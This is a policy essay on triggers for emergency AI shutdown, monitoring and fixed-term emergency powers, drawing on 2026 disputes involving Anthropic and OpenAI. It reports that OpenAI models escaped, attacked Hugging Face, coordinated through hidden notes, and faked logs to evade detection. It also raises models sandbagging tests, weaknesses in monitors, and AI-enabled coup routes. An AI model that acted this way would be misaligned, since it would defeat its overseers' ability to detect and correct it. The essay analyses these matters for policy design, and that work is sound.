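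These promises go far beyond repairing one fault, and Anthropic made them while the government was keeping the company's newest models off the market. They may well make future releases safer, though, and some continued work Anthropic was already doing. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but he didn't say what would count as either. Christopher Padilla, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, welcomed the end of the controls but saw "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in the administration's approach, CyberScoop reported.

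### What a statute would have changed

If the government had put its basis for the order in writing, it would have had to choose its reason. If it feared Fable's bypass, it would have had to explain why a fault that other models could match was an emergency. If it feared Chinese access to Mythos, it might have been enough to cut off the suspect organisation, and hospitals, banks and software companies could have kept using the models for defence.

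Four members of the House asked for much of this on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They requested the technical evaluations behind the order, the criteria for lifting it, and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether the department had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the export-control statute requires for emerging technologies. One of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later.

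The effect of a time limit depends on its length. That bill's 45-day limit would have run until 27 July, long after the actual controls ended. ARI's 72-hour limit would have expired at 5:21 p.m. on Monday, 15 June, the day the talks at the Commerce Department failed. By then the government would have had to go to court with Amazon's report and the NSA's view, and Anthropic could have responded with its comparison to other models. A judge might have extended the order for a week so that CAISI could check that comparison, the most important fact to verify.

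The negotiations produced a repair, which a hearing might not have done, because a judge who simply struck down the order would have left the fault in place. A statute could address this by letting the reviewer uphold a halt only until the company fixes a named problem.

Ordinary lawsuits are too slow to do the reviewer's job. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the order in federal court on 23 June, as The Next Web (2026) reported, but the controls ended a week later. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A judge struck down that designation only in late August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Six months is longer than most decision windows an AI emergency might allow.

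### A released model and a willing company

The June dispute was about the safeguards on a finished product, which made the facts unusually easy to check. Amazon could test Fable 5 because it was on sale, and Anthropic could run the same tasks on its competitors' models. In the ten-day case only the developer has the system, and there may be nothing to compare it with. Fable 5 also stayed the same during the dispute, whereas a system in a fast takeoff might change.

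An export-control letter would not stop the work in the ten-day case. It could bar foreign employees from the system, which would hurt any AI laboratory, but the company's American staff could keep using it for research, so a crisis clause has to cover internal use directly.

Anthropic also obeyed. It disagreed in public, but it controlled the servers and switched off access the same night. The episode therefore provides little evidence about how a government would enforce a halt against a company that hid its work or believed that stopping would let a rival win, and none about a model that had already escaped.

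The earlier quarrel with the Pentagon makes the government's motives hard to judge. The Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. But officials also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to approved customers at first. OpenAI agreed, so nobody knows whether it would have received the same order if it had refused.

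## Automatic responses agreed in advance

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic took 18 days to settle whether Fable 5 could return. They would have had less to settle if they had agreed beforehand which test result would take a model offline and which would bring it back. A pre-delegated automatic response is an agreement of this kind.

### The four settings

Anyone who drafts an automatic response has to choose four settings:

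1. the condition: what to measure, and what level counts as dangerous
2. the action: what happens when the measurement reaches that level
3. the override: who can cancel the action, and on what grounds
4. the reset: what has to happen before normal work resumes

The emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor is an automatic response agreed in advance. If the pressure or the reaction rate passes a limit, control rods drop into the core within seconds. Operators have little power to block the shutdown, and they must find the cause before they restart the reactor.

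In the ten-day case, the condition might be that on-site evaluators repeat the network test and the system breaks into at least three of ten practice networks. The company would then have to suspend internal use of the system for 72 hours. A judge on call could cancel the suspension if the evaluators found a fault in the test. Use would resume after 72 hours unless an official had issued an ordinary order by then. The managers could still argue that the test was faulty, but the system would stay suspended during the dispute.

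Whoever can override an automatic response ultimately controls it. If managers can override the alarm, it is only advice, but if nobody can, a faulty test can switch off software that hospitals rely on.

Some automatic responses still involve people. Under full automation, software stops the model when the trigger reading comes in. Leaders can instead authorize someone on site in advance, such as a security engineer on the night shift, to order the stop without asking anyone. This avoids the wait for permission and keeps a person in place who can notice when a reading makes no sense, though managers can put that person under pressure.

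The action a trigger sets off matters even more. An automatic stop that misfires delays the developer, whereas an automatic grant of added power, such as government control of every large data centre, gives somebody a reason to prolong the emergency. If that person also influences the measurement, the automatic trigger is no safer than a self-declared emergency, though it looks more objective. A trigger that grants power therefore has to be far more accurate than one that only stops work.

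### How often the alarm would be wrong

Suppose the chance of a real emergency in any given week is 1 in 500, or about one emergency a decade, and an alarm catches 99% of emergencies but misfires in 1% of quiet weeks. Over 50,000 weeks, the alarm would catch 99 of 100 emergencies and misfire in 499 of the 49,900 quiet weeks. Only 99 of the 598 alarms, about one in six, would be real, and there would be a false alarm roughly every two years.

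In general, if *q* is the weekly chance of an emergency, *d* the share of emergencies the alarm catches and *f* the share of quiet weeks in which it misfires:

share of alarms that are real = *qd* ÷ (*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

Because the probability of a real emergency, *q*, is so small, even a tiny false-alarm rate, *f*, produces more false alarms than true ones. Requiring two independent alarms to go off in the same week greatly reduces false alarms, because if each misfires in 1% of weeks, both would misfire together in only 0.01% of weeks.

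| Design | Alarms that are real | Time between false alarms | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 17% | 2 years | 1% |
| Two independent alarms, both required | 95% | 190 years | 2% |
| Three independent alarms, any two required | 87% | 65 years | 0.03% |
| Two alarms, where half of one's misfires also set off the other | 28% | 4 years | 2% |

Many nuclear reactors use a voting rule like the one in the third row, because it tolerates one broken sensor in either direction.

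The last row is the most likely result for AI if both alarms use the same tests. Two laboratories that run the same set of practice attacks will both get a false alarm if the attacks are easier than their designers thought. A model that recognises the tests and deliberately underperforms will set off neither alarm. Independent alarms have to fail for different reasons. For example, a test of the model's skills could be paired with a monitor on network traffic leaving the building, because a badly designed test does not create traffic.

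One alarm is accurate enough to justify a short halt, for which the break-even probability was about 2%. Neither one alarm nor two alarms with shared faults is accurate enough to justify added power, which needed a probability of a third to a half.

The results depend on guesses about *q*, which nobody knows. If real emergencies were ten times rarer than assumed, only about 2% of single alarms would be real, and even a short halt would barely be worthwhile. More frequent checks also cause more false alarms. An alarm with a 1% error rate on every hourly check would misfire about every four days. A faster automatic response needs more frequent checks, so each check must be more accurate.

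The longer a halt lasts, the more time a developer loses to a false alarm. If there were one false alarm every two years, three-day halts would take up about 0.4% of a developer's time, and 45-day halts would take up about 6%.

### What happened when stock markets automated

After the crash of 1987, US regulators introduced a market-wide "circuit breaker" that automatically stops stock trading when prices fall too far. It tripped only once before 2020, in October 1997, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. Under the present rules, which JD Supra sets out, trading on all US exchanges pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% limit stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

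Researchers disagree about how much those halts helped. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that selling pressure eased after trading resumed and that traders had held back just before the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more widely just after trading resumed, but that buyers returned, especially to the shares that had fallen furthest.

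*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) is more critical. In its model, traders who expect to be locked in sell while they still can, so prices swing harder as the market nears the limit and a halt becomes more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. The paper reports that market data support the model, but it also finds that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall. Chen told MIT Sloan that he doubted that such frequent pauses were necessary in March 2020, when the market was reacting to a real shock.

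China's circuit breaker did much worse. It took effect on 4 January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and a halt for the day after 7%. Shares began falling at the opening bell that day and reached the 5% limit shortly after 1 p.m., according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). When trading resumed, they hit the 7% limit within minutes. The same thing happened on 7 January, and the regulator then suspended the mechanism. Its spokesman said that "the negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

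The spokesman also denied that the limits were the main cause of the slump, and he had some grounds for this. According to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017), a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January, and some analysts expected them to sell more than 1 trillion yuan of shares. This gave investors a reason to sell early, with or without the limits. But Kim, Suardi and Zhao conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to steady the market and added to volatility and speculation.

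The spacing of the limits probably mattered too. In China only two percentage points separated the pause from the full halt, compared with six between the US limits, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the pause had to hurry.

An AI developer whose model is approaching the level that would halt its training also has a reason to finish the run or release the model before the halt applies. A drafter can reduce that incentive by making the first response mild, such as extra monitoring, and setting the halt at a much higher level.

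The record of market halts is weaker evidence of whether an AI alarm would be accurate. An exchange can measure exactly how far the index has fallen, and the fall is the event the halt addresses. An AI test score is an indirect and disputed sign of a danger that may not have caused any harm yet.

### What a person can catch

Nuclear planners had to decide what would happen if an attack left no time to reach the country's leader. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorised certain senior US commanders to use nuclear weapons in that situation. By the 1960s, secret instructions also called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if an attack killed the president or cut off contact with him, even if the attack was an accident or came from only one of them. President Johnson changed the instructions in October 1968 to allow a limited response.

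The Soviet Union later built a system called Perimeter. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the military command, it would give a few officers in a bunker the authority to launch. The designers considered leaving the officers out but decided against it.

A false alarm in September 1983 shows why someone might want a person to assess a warning before any response begins. Shortly after midnight on the 26th, a Soviet warning satellite signaled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to advise his superiors. He reported a malfunction because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had detected nothing. The satellite had misidentified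 sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket flames.

Petrov used information that was not in the satellite data. A rule to respond if the satellite reported five missiles would have treated the reading as genuine, since the system gave it high confidence. But Petrov was not the last safeguard, because his superiors would still have had to decide. He later said he had been far from certain, and a different officer might have passed the warning on.

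People also get such decisions wrong. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them.

The best time for a person to check an AI emergency trigger depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. A mistaken 72-hour pause does little harm, so the pause can start automatically and a person can check the alarm afterwards. Someone in Petrov's position at an AI company would then have hours to notice that a reading made no sense, while the system stayed paused. A person has to check before any irreversible action, such as a nuclear launch or wiping infected machines.

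### A precise trigger that paid late

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through related contracts. Investors received high interest, but their money could go to poor countries if an outbreak met the contract's conditions. For a coronavirus, the outbreak had to be at least 12 weeks old, have caused enough deaths in enough countries, and still be growing at a specified rate.

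The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. The 12 weeks ended in late March, but the firm that calculated the results did not confirm until mid-April that the outbreak had met the growth condition. The bonds and related contracts then paid about $196 million. The world had over two million known cases by then, and money for testing and protective equipment would have been worth far more if it had arrived earlier.

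An earlier Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo killed more than 2,200 people between 2018 and 2020. The bonds paid nothing because the contract required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and the outbreak barely crossed the border.

Nobody broke the rules in either case. Investors wanted protection from paying out on a false alarm, and each extra condition gave them more of it, but also slowed payments and caused outbreaks to be missed. An AI developer negotiating the terms of an automatic halt would also want to avoid false alarms, so it would ask for confirmed harm, repeated tests and agreement between experts. Each of these sounds reasonable individually, but together they could prevent almost all false alarms but make real ones almost always late.

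### What AI companies promised

AI companies have written if-then commitments since 2023, in the frontier safety policies that Zhang and colleagues describe. Governments have begun to build on them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and to estimate when their models might pass the highest tier reached so far. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a similar framework. But in both places, companies still set most of their own thresholds.

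By late 2026 these commitments had proved hard to keep. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with a more conditional one, arguing that pausing would do little good while its rivals continued.

A threshold does little to restrain a company that also decides what the threshold means, as in the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk, and critics said that OpenAI then failed to add the safeguards the framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July reportedly ran on their own for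 days, which would seem to meet that condition too (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026).

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level for cyberattacks. The framework's April 2025 version called for OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. For two weeks, OpenAI paused one kind of training on the models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold and delayed many other jobs until they met a stricter security standard, but some work on Astra continued.

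This is probably the clearest case so far of a capability threshold slowing a leading AI company. But OpenAI chose the length and scope of the pause itself, and it announced at the same time that it would revise the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The revision may well improve the rules, since the old ones had not prevented the July breakout, but it also means that outsiders cannot know in advance what OpenAI will do when the next model reaches a threshold.

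### OpenAI's plan for autonomous shutdown

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, describes monitoring with several levels of response and an end goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It gives no date for reaching that goal and does not define a severe issue. News reports of the plan followed in early September, based on a letter to two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, as The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) explains.

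The system OpenAI was using in August was only partly automatic, because staff still had to carry out any pause. AI monitors looked for signs that a model was breaking out of its limits and alerted staff to any likely breach of an important security boundary. Staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Doubt therefore led to a pause, whereas in the June negotiations it led to more talks. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

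The July incident suggests that this default matters more than a better detector. Casar (2026), replying to OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the evaluations continued both times. After the second alert, OpenAI's security team repaired the damaged service and restarted the tests without understanding how the models had been communicating. The attack on Hugging Face began less than a week later. A rule keeping the tests off until somebody explained the alert would have given the team more time to investigate.

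OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, but the company had used what it learned from its investigation to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so they may do worse against a breakout that looks different.

Making the shutdown fully autonomous would bring back the problem of shared faults. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If a company trains both the monitor and the model it watches using similar data and methods, the two may have the same blind spots. A monitor from another developer would be more independent, but few companies would want a competitor's software reading their unreleased models' reasoning.

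### Bills that supply a switch without a trigger

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. It would require developers above a certain size to maintain the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, but no shutdown would be automatic.

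The table compares the bill with two of the automatic or partly automatic stops above.

| Setting | US stock markets | OpenAI's alert rule | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Share index falls 7% in a day | Monitors find a likely breach of a critical boundary | The Secretary determines that an incident has occurred |
| Action | 15-minute halt | Staff pause the activity | Whatever proportionate action the Secretary orders |
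| Override | None built in | Staff show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | The Secretary reconsiders, or a court rules |
| Reset | Trading resumes by itself | Someone has to approve a restart | None stated |

The bill's condition would be met too late in many emergencies. Covered incidents include loss of control, interference with a shutdown, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. An incident counts only if it has already happened outside "structured testing". The ten-day case would not qualify, because the system broke into networks during a test. Whether the July breakout would qualify is uncertain, because OpenAI could argue that its models were taking a test, and the government could reply that the test ended when they escaped.

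A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary had not answered after five days, the request would count as refused. The order has no end date, whereas a provisional order under the July FRONTIER Act lapses if the official does nothing.

The bill would still help with automation by requiring companies to build the switch that an automatic response depends on. It would also require regulators to consider partial measures, such as moving a model's users to an earlier version. Companies that ignored an order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

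Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a switch, but would let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the subject, which Kennedy rejected as a delay.

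A size threshold like the one in Lieu's bill would answer most of Paul's objection. A bigger weakness is that the company holding Kennedy's switch would lose money by using it. Companies sometimes stop anyway, as OpenAI did in August, but a rule that relies on this adds little to what they can already do. Neither bill looked close to passing. The day before Kennedy's attempt, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* that senators in both parties expected no movement on AI legislation.

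### The case for automation

Automatic responses have the advantage of speed. In June, even a company that obeyed needed hours to switch off its models. In July, OpenAI's models ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers and had administrator-level access across several clusters by the following day. A person who had to seek permission might well have acted too late, but software could have cut the connection in seconds.

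Automation also leaves less room for abuse. If an alarm fires at the same score for every company, the government cannot use it to single out one it has quarrelled with, as it had with Anthropic before the June order. Automation also protects officials, who would otherwise risk their careers by ordering a needless halt or missing an emergency.

The third advantage is that an automatic stop can reassure rivals. Two countries might each be willing to pause at a dangerous level of capability if the other did too, but each may suspect that the other's leaders would find an excuse not to. A stop that neither government could cancel alone would prevent that. Some of Perimeter's designers similarly hoped that leaders who were sure they could retaliate would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. A government that was sure its rival would stop could also wait for better evidence.

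A promise to respond automatically convinces a rival only if the rival can check it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter, its nuclear retaliation system, secret, so the system could not deter anyone. An AI treaty would need inspectors to confirm that each country's shutdown switch worked and covered every large cluster. Without inspectors, a country that honestly built a switch would be easier to stop than a rival that had not.

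### Gaming, sabotage and surprise

A known threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. They could divide one large training run into several, tune a model to score slightly under the limit, or leave the most capable version out of the tests. The model may do some of this itself. Casar noted that, in the July incident, investigators found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter logs to avoid detection. Evaluators can counter this by keeping part of each test secret, changing it often, and choosing which models to examine. A mild first response also helps, because developers gain less by avoiding extra monitoring than by avoiding a shutdown.

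An adversary could also trip the alarm on purpose. The 1% misfire rate assumes that misfires are accidental, and someone who can forge the evidence can make the rate as high as they like. A foreign government might plant signs of a breakout at the leading American laboratory just before its own model is ready. A criminal might trip the alarm to halt an AI system that defends a bank, then attack the bank. Stock markets face less risk of deliberate triggering, because moving the whole index by 7% would take enormous sums of money.

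The best protection is to require two signals from different places, at least one of them hard for an outsider to reach. A narrow stop also helps. If an alarm inside a laboratory suspends only the research system that set it off, a saboteur delays a rival by just a few days, and the bank keeps its defences. Lieu's idea of moving users to an earlier version would limit the damage further. None of this protects against a saboteur who works inside the company and can reach both signals.

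Emergencies that nobody foresaw are a harder problem. In May, OpenAI's models began leaving notes for each other in a service meant for downloading software packages, and later used it to coordinate their attacks. A drafter would be unlikely to list that as a condition in advance. Broad conditions, such as any unexplained connection to the internet, would have caught it, but they also trigger more false alarms. The Ebola outbreak was likewise a real emergency, but it differed slightly from what the bond contract's terms required. Somebody therefore still needs the authority to act when no agreed condition is met, and those decisions would again need review.

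### Who sets the numbers

Automatic triggers still involve discretion, because someone chooses the threshold. A government could set the threshold low enough to halt any company it chooses, or high enough that a favoured company never reaches it. Companies have the best technical knowledge, so they are likely to have the most influence over the thresholds. That influence will be hard to see, because few voters would notice if a limit moved from three practice networks in ten to six in ten.

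Defenders of automation can reply that bias is easier to catch in a published rule than in a decision made during an emergency. Legislators can debate the threshold before anyone knows which company it will affect first, and journalists and rivals can compare a new threshold with the old one. This reply holds as long as the threshold stays fixed, but progress in AI can make a threshold obsolete within months, so a regulator has to be able to change it. A regulator who can change it quickly can also raise it just before a favoured company crosses it.

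A drafter can set different rules for lowering and raising a threshold. Lowering it, which makes a stop more likely, could take effect at once, while raising it could require a public explanation and a wait of perhaps 90 days. If a threshold proved too strict, developers would face some needless short halts during the wait. For a trigger that grants added power, the delay should instead apply to lowering the threshold, because that is the dangerous change.

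The override and the switch itself need the same care. Casar asked OpenAI about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, and said that the company had neither confirmed nor denied them. If staff can disconnect an alarm without anyone outside knowing, it matters little who chose its threshold. A rule could require the monitor to send a regular signal to an outside evaluator and treat loss of the signal as an alarm. Connections sometimes fail by accident, so this would add some false alarms, and a three-day pause for each one would soon turn engineers against the arrangement. Phoning the site and allowing an hour to restore the signal would resolve most of them.

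## Fixed terms and the routes to permanent emergency rule

An official can gain an emergency power for good reasons and then keep it too long. The usual protection is to grant the power for a fixed term, so that anyone who wants to extend it has to get it approved again. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 45 want to end an emergency power, 45 want to keep it and 10 would rather not vote. Neither side has a majority, so the power continues unless it was granted with an end date, in which case it lapses.

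A fixed term on emergency powers can fail because whoever decides on renewal approves every extension, or because the holder does something irreversible before the term ends. The first failure is common and well documented. The second is rarer, but a fast takeoff would make it much easier.

### Renewal in the United States

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after a Senate committee set up to study a 1950 emergency found that four emergencies were still in force. Under the act, a new emergency declared by the president ends after a year unless the president renews it. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* reports 48 in force. The oldest, which dates from November 1979 and blocks Iranian government property, was still in force according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), which lists 91 declarations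 up to June 2026. According to the watchdog group POGO, a declaration makes more than 130 powers available, including control over industrial production and the closing of communications facilities.

Most of these emergencies are a legal basis for sanctions on foreigners, and few people would call the sanctions on Iran rule by decree. But the list shows that a yearly expiry date does little to end an emergency when the person holding the powers decides whether to renew it. When the main export-control statute lapsed in 2001, the president declared an emergency to keep its rules in force. Congress permanently replaced most of that statute in 2018, yet the president was still renewing the emergency in August 2025. A second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the previous year's notice had gone out early, but the president still renewed it that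 March.

The act also requires both houses of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on each emergency. A Senate committee did so twice for the Iran emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) found no public record of another such discussion for about 25 years. By February 2025, members had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency. One became law, ending the COVID-19 emergency in 2023.

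Under the 1976 act, Congress could originally end an emergency by a simple majority of both houses, using a resolution that the president could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot overrule the executive without sending the measure to the president for signature. If the president vetoes it, the Niskanen Center explains, Congress now needs two-thirds of both houses to end the emergency. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives, if everyone votes.

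In February 2026, the U.S. House passed *H. J. Res. 72* (2026), which would end the emergency behind the president's tariffs on Canada. The Senate had also voted against those tariffs, but neither majority was large enough to override a veto, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Council on Foreign Relations put the chances of an override "between zero and nil".

Under the *Chadha* ruling, the US Congress could not write an AI crisis clause that lets it cancel an emergency by simple majority. It could write one under which the emergency power lapses unless Congress passes a law to extend it, because a president cannot veto a lapse.

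### El Salvador's thirty-day term

El Salvador's constitution sets a 30-day term, much shorter than the American act's, and lets the legislature decide whether to renew it. The Legislative Assembly first suspended constitutional rights on 27 March 2022, after a burst of more than 80 killings. In November 2026 it approved the 57th extension, which runs to 27 December, according to Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026). La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026) reported in September that police had made more than 93,000 arrests, roughly one for every 65 people in the country.

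Diario Co Latino's *Asamblea concede prórroga 56 del régimen de excepción* (2026) reported that the 56th extension of El Salvador's state of exception passed with 57 votes in the 60-seat assembly. President Nayib Bukele's party dominates the assembly, and renewal seems to have become a formality. If each renewal had carried even a 5% chance of refusal, the odds of 57 approvals in a row would have been about 1 in 19.

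Supporters can point to 224 days without a homicide in 2026 by late September, a count from News Millenium's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba prórroga del régimen de excepción* (2026), which presents the government's case. Voters re-elected Bukele by a huge margin in 2024. Most of the fall in the murder rate since its 2015 peak came before the emergency began, but many Salvadorans credit the emergency with the rest.

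The constitution allows an extension only while the circumstances that caused the emergency continue. The wave of killings ended long ago, but the assembly now treats the calm as a reason to extend the emergency. If no AI disaster happened during the first 90 days, an official with emergency powers over AI could similarly claim that the powers had prevented one, and nobody could easily prove otherwise.

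### A 150-day limit that held

The United States tested a stricter kind of limit in 2026. On 20 February the Supreme Court ruled that emergency powers did not allow the president to impose tariffs. President Trump then used section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which permits tariffs for 150 days. A 10% tariff on most imports began on 24 February, at the same minute customs officers stopped collecting the emergency tariffs, according to White & Case's *Trump Administration Imposes 10% Section 122 Tariff*. Only Congress could extend the new tariff beyond 24 July.

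Congress did not extend the tariff, and it ended on time. But that same day the government began charging 10% to 12.5% on goods from dozens of economies under section 301 of the same act, according to Xinhua's *U.S. to impose new tariffs under Section 301 investigations* (2026). S&P Global's *US trade policy is shifting from temporary tariffs to enduring leverage* (2026) notes that the president could use several other tariff powers without new legislation.

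The limit still had some effect, because officials had to investigate a country and find that it engaged in unfair trade practices before they could use Section 301 against it. But Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, called Section 301 a "more durable" option, and importers kept paying tariffs. France similarly ended its state of emergency in 2017, after almost two years, by moving several of the powers into ordinary law.

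If a crisis clause gives an official control of computing resources for 90 days, the official may be able to keep that control afterwards under a defence-production or export-control law. A drafter therefore has to check which powers in other laws could replace the one that expires. The exclusivity clause in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would block some of these substitutes, but only for restrictions on models.

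### What happens across many countries

In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2021) compared periods with and without a declared state of emergency in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. Democracy was 75% more likely to erode during an emergency. The absolute increase depends on the starting risk. If 4 in 100 democracies would otherwise erode in a given year, 7 in 100 would erode under a state of emergency.

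In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt tested whether strong emergency powers help governments cope with natural disasters. They scored constitutions on the advantages an emergency gives the executive and compared death tolls, controlling for each disaster's severity. More people died where the executive gained more from an emergency. Basic rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. They had not expected the higher death tolls, and think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for taking power.

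None of this proves that emergency powers cause the damage. Governments declare emergencies during wars, riots and economic collapse, which can weaken a democracy on their own. A leader who plans to dismantle democracy may also declare an emergency as the first step, in which case a stricter law might only have changed the method. Countries with weak public services may lose more people in floods and also write constitutions that favour the executive. Statistical controls can reduce these problems but not remove them, because governments don't declare emergencies at random.

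The studies also provide little evidence about orders telling a company to switch off a machine, because they cover emergencies in which governments suspended rights or took on new authority. They do support caution about granting governments new powers, and a drafter who wanted to ignore them would need a reason to think AI emergencies will be safer.

### When the end date comes too late

Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. It was due to expire on 1 April 1937, or sooner if another government took office. Within 112 days the government had made the Nazi party the only legal one. Before the act expired, a Reichstag elected from a single list extended it. The renewal hardly mattered, because the government had taken the decisive steps in the first tenth of the four-year term.

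A fast takeoff could allow similar steps within a much shorter grant. Suppose that in the ten-day case, the legislature gives the official control of the developer's system for 90 days and halts its competitors. The danger would grow as follows:

1. The official has the only access to the most capable system, and nobody outside can check how the official uses it.
2. The system helps to improve itself while the competitors stand still.
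3. The official puts copies to work in ministries, police forces and computer networks, perhaps for honest reasons.
4. On day 90 the grant expires, but the people who would enforce the expiry now depend on systems the official controls.

How serious this is depends on the pace of progress. At the recent rate, competitors could close a 90-day lead. At ten times that rate, algorithmic efficiency would grow 83-fold in 90 days, and competitors who then resumed at the same fast pace would stay 90 days behind for as long as the official kept going.

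Ninety days is still a short time to take over a country. Factories cannot build a robot army that quickly, and a system that designs a new weapon has to test it. Hacking existing weapons or reading every official's messages would be faster. Much therefore depends on what the government had automated before the emergency began. If human soldiers and civil servants still do the work, an official who ignores the end date needs their help.

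### When nobody is left to refuse

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that even dictators have had to rely on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse. AI systems that can do those jobs would remove this limit, and the paper describes three ways this could happen. A leader could openly require government AI systems to obey the leader personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems, which later generations would inherit because each generation helps to design the next. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover or hack the armed forces.

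In one of their scenarios, a country buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The head of state insists that the robots follow the commander-in-chief's orders, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state. In the rush, nobody specifies which comes first. As a result, the robots will in some circumstances obey illegal orders from the head of state that could enable a coup.

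An emergency makes each of these routes easier because it provides a reason for haste, secrecy and central control. The resulting regime could also last longer than any earlier dictatorship, because a ruler who replaced human supporters with loyal AI systems would no longer depend on people who grow old, change their minds or demand a share of power.

The argument assumes AI far more capable than today's, including robots that can do a soldier's work, and governments that deploy it widely. But refusal can become a weaker check on unlawful orders well before full automation. Rozenshtein cites a US military project in which 20 people using AI do video analysis that once took 2,000. If each person has a 1% chance of refusing or reporting an unlawful order, it is nearly certain that at least one of 2,000 people will do so, but the chance is only 18% with 20 people.

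Rozenshtein is concerned with the American presidency. Presidents have always found it hard to control nearly three million federal employees, who can delay an order, misread it or never hear of it. An AI system trained on a president's speeches and decisions could check every memo against the president's wishes, and even supply a presidential opinion on matters the president has never considered. Rozenshtein suggests that bureaucratic delay, which lawyers who favour strong presidential control regard as a defect, may help protect the country from tyranny.

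He adds that past emergencies ended largely because the crises did. AI attacks may be a constant threat, so a president could always point to the next one. Congress could limit emergency declarations to 30 or 60 days, but he expects any president to veto such a limit.

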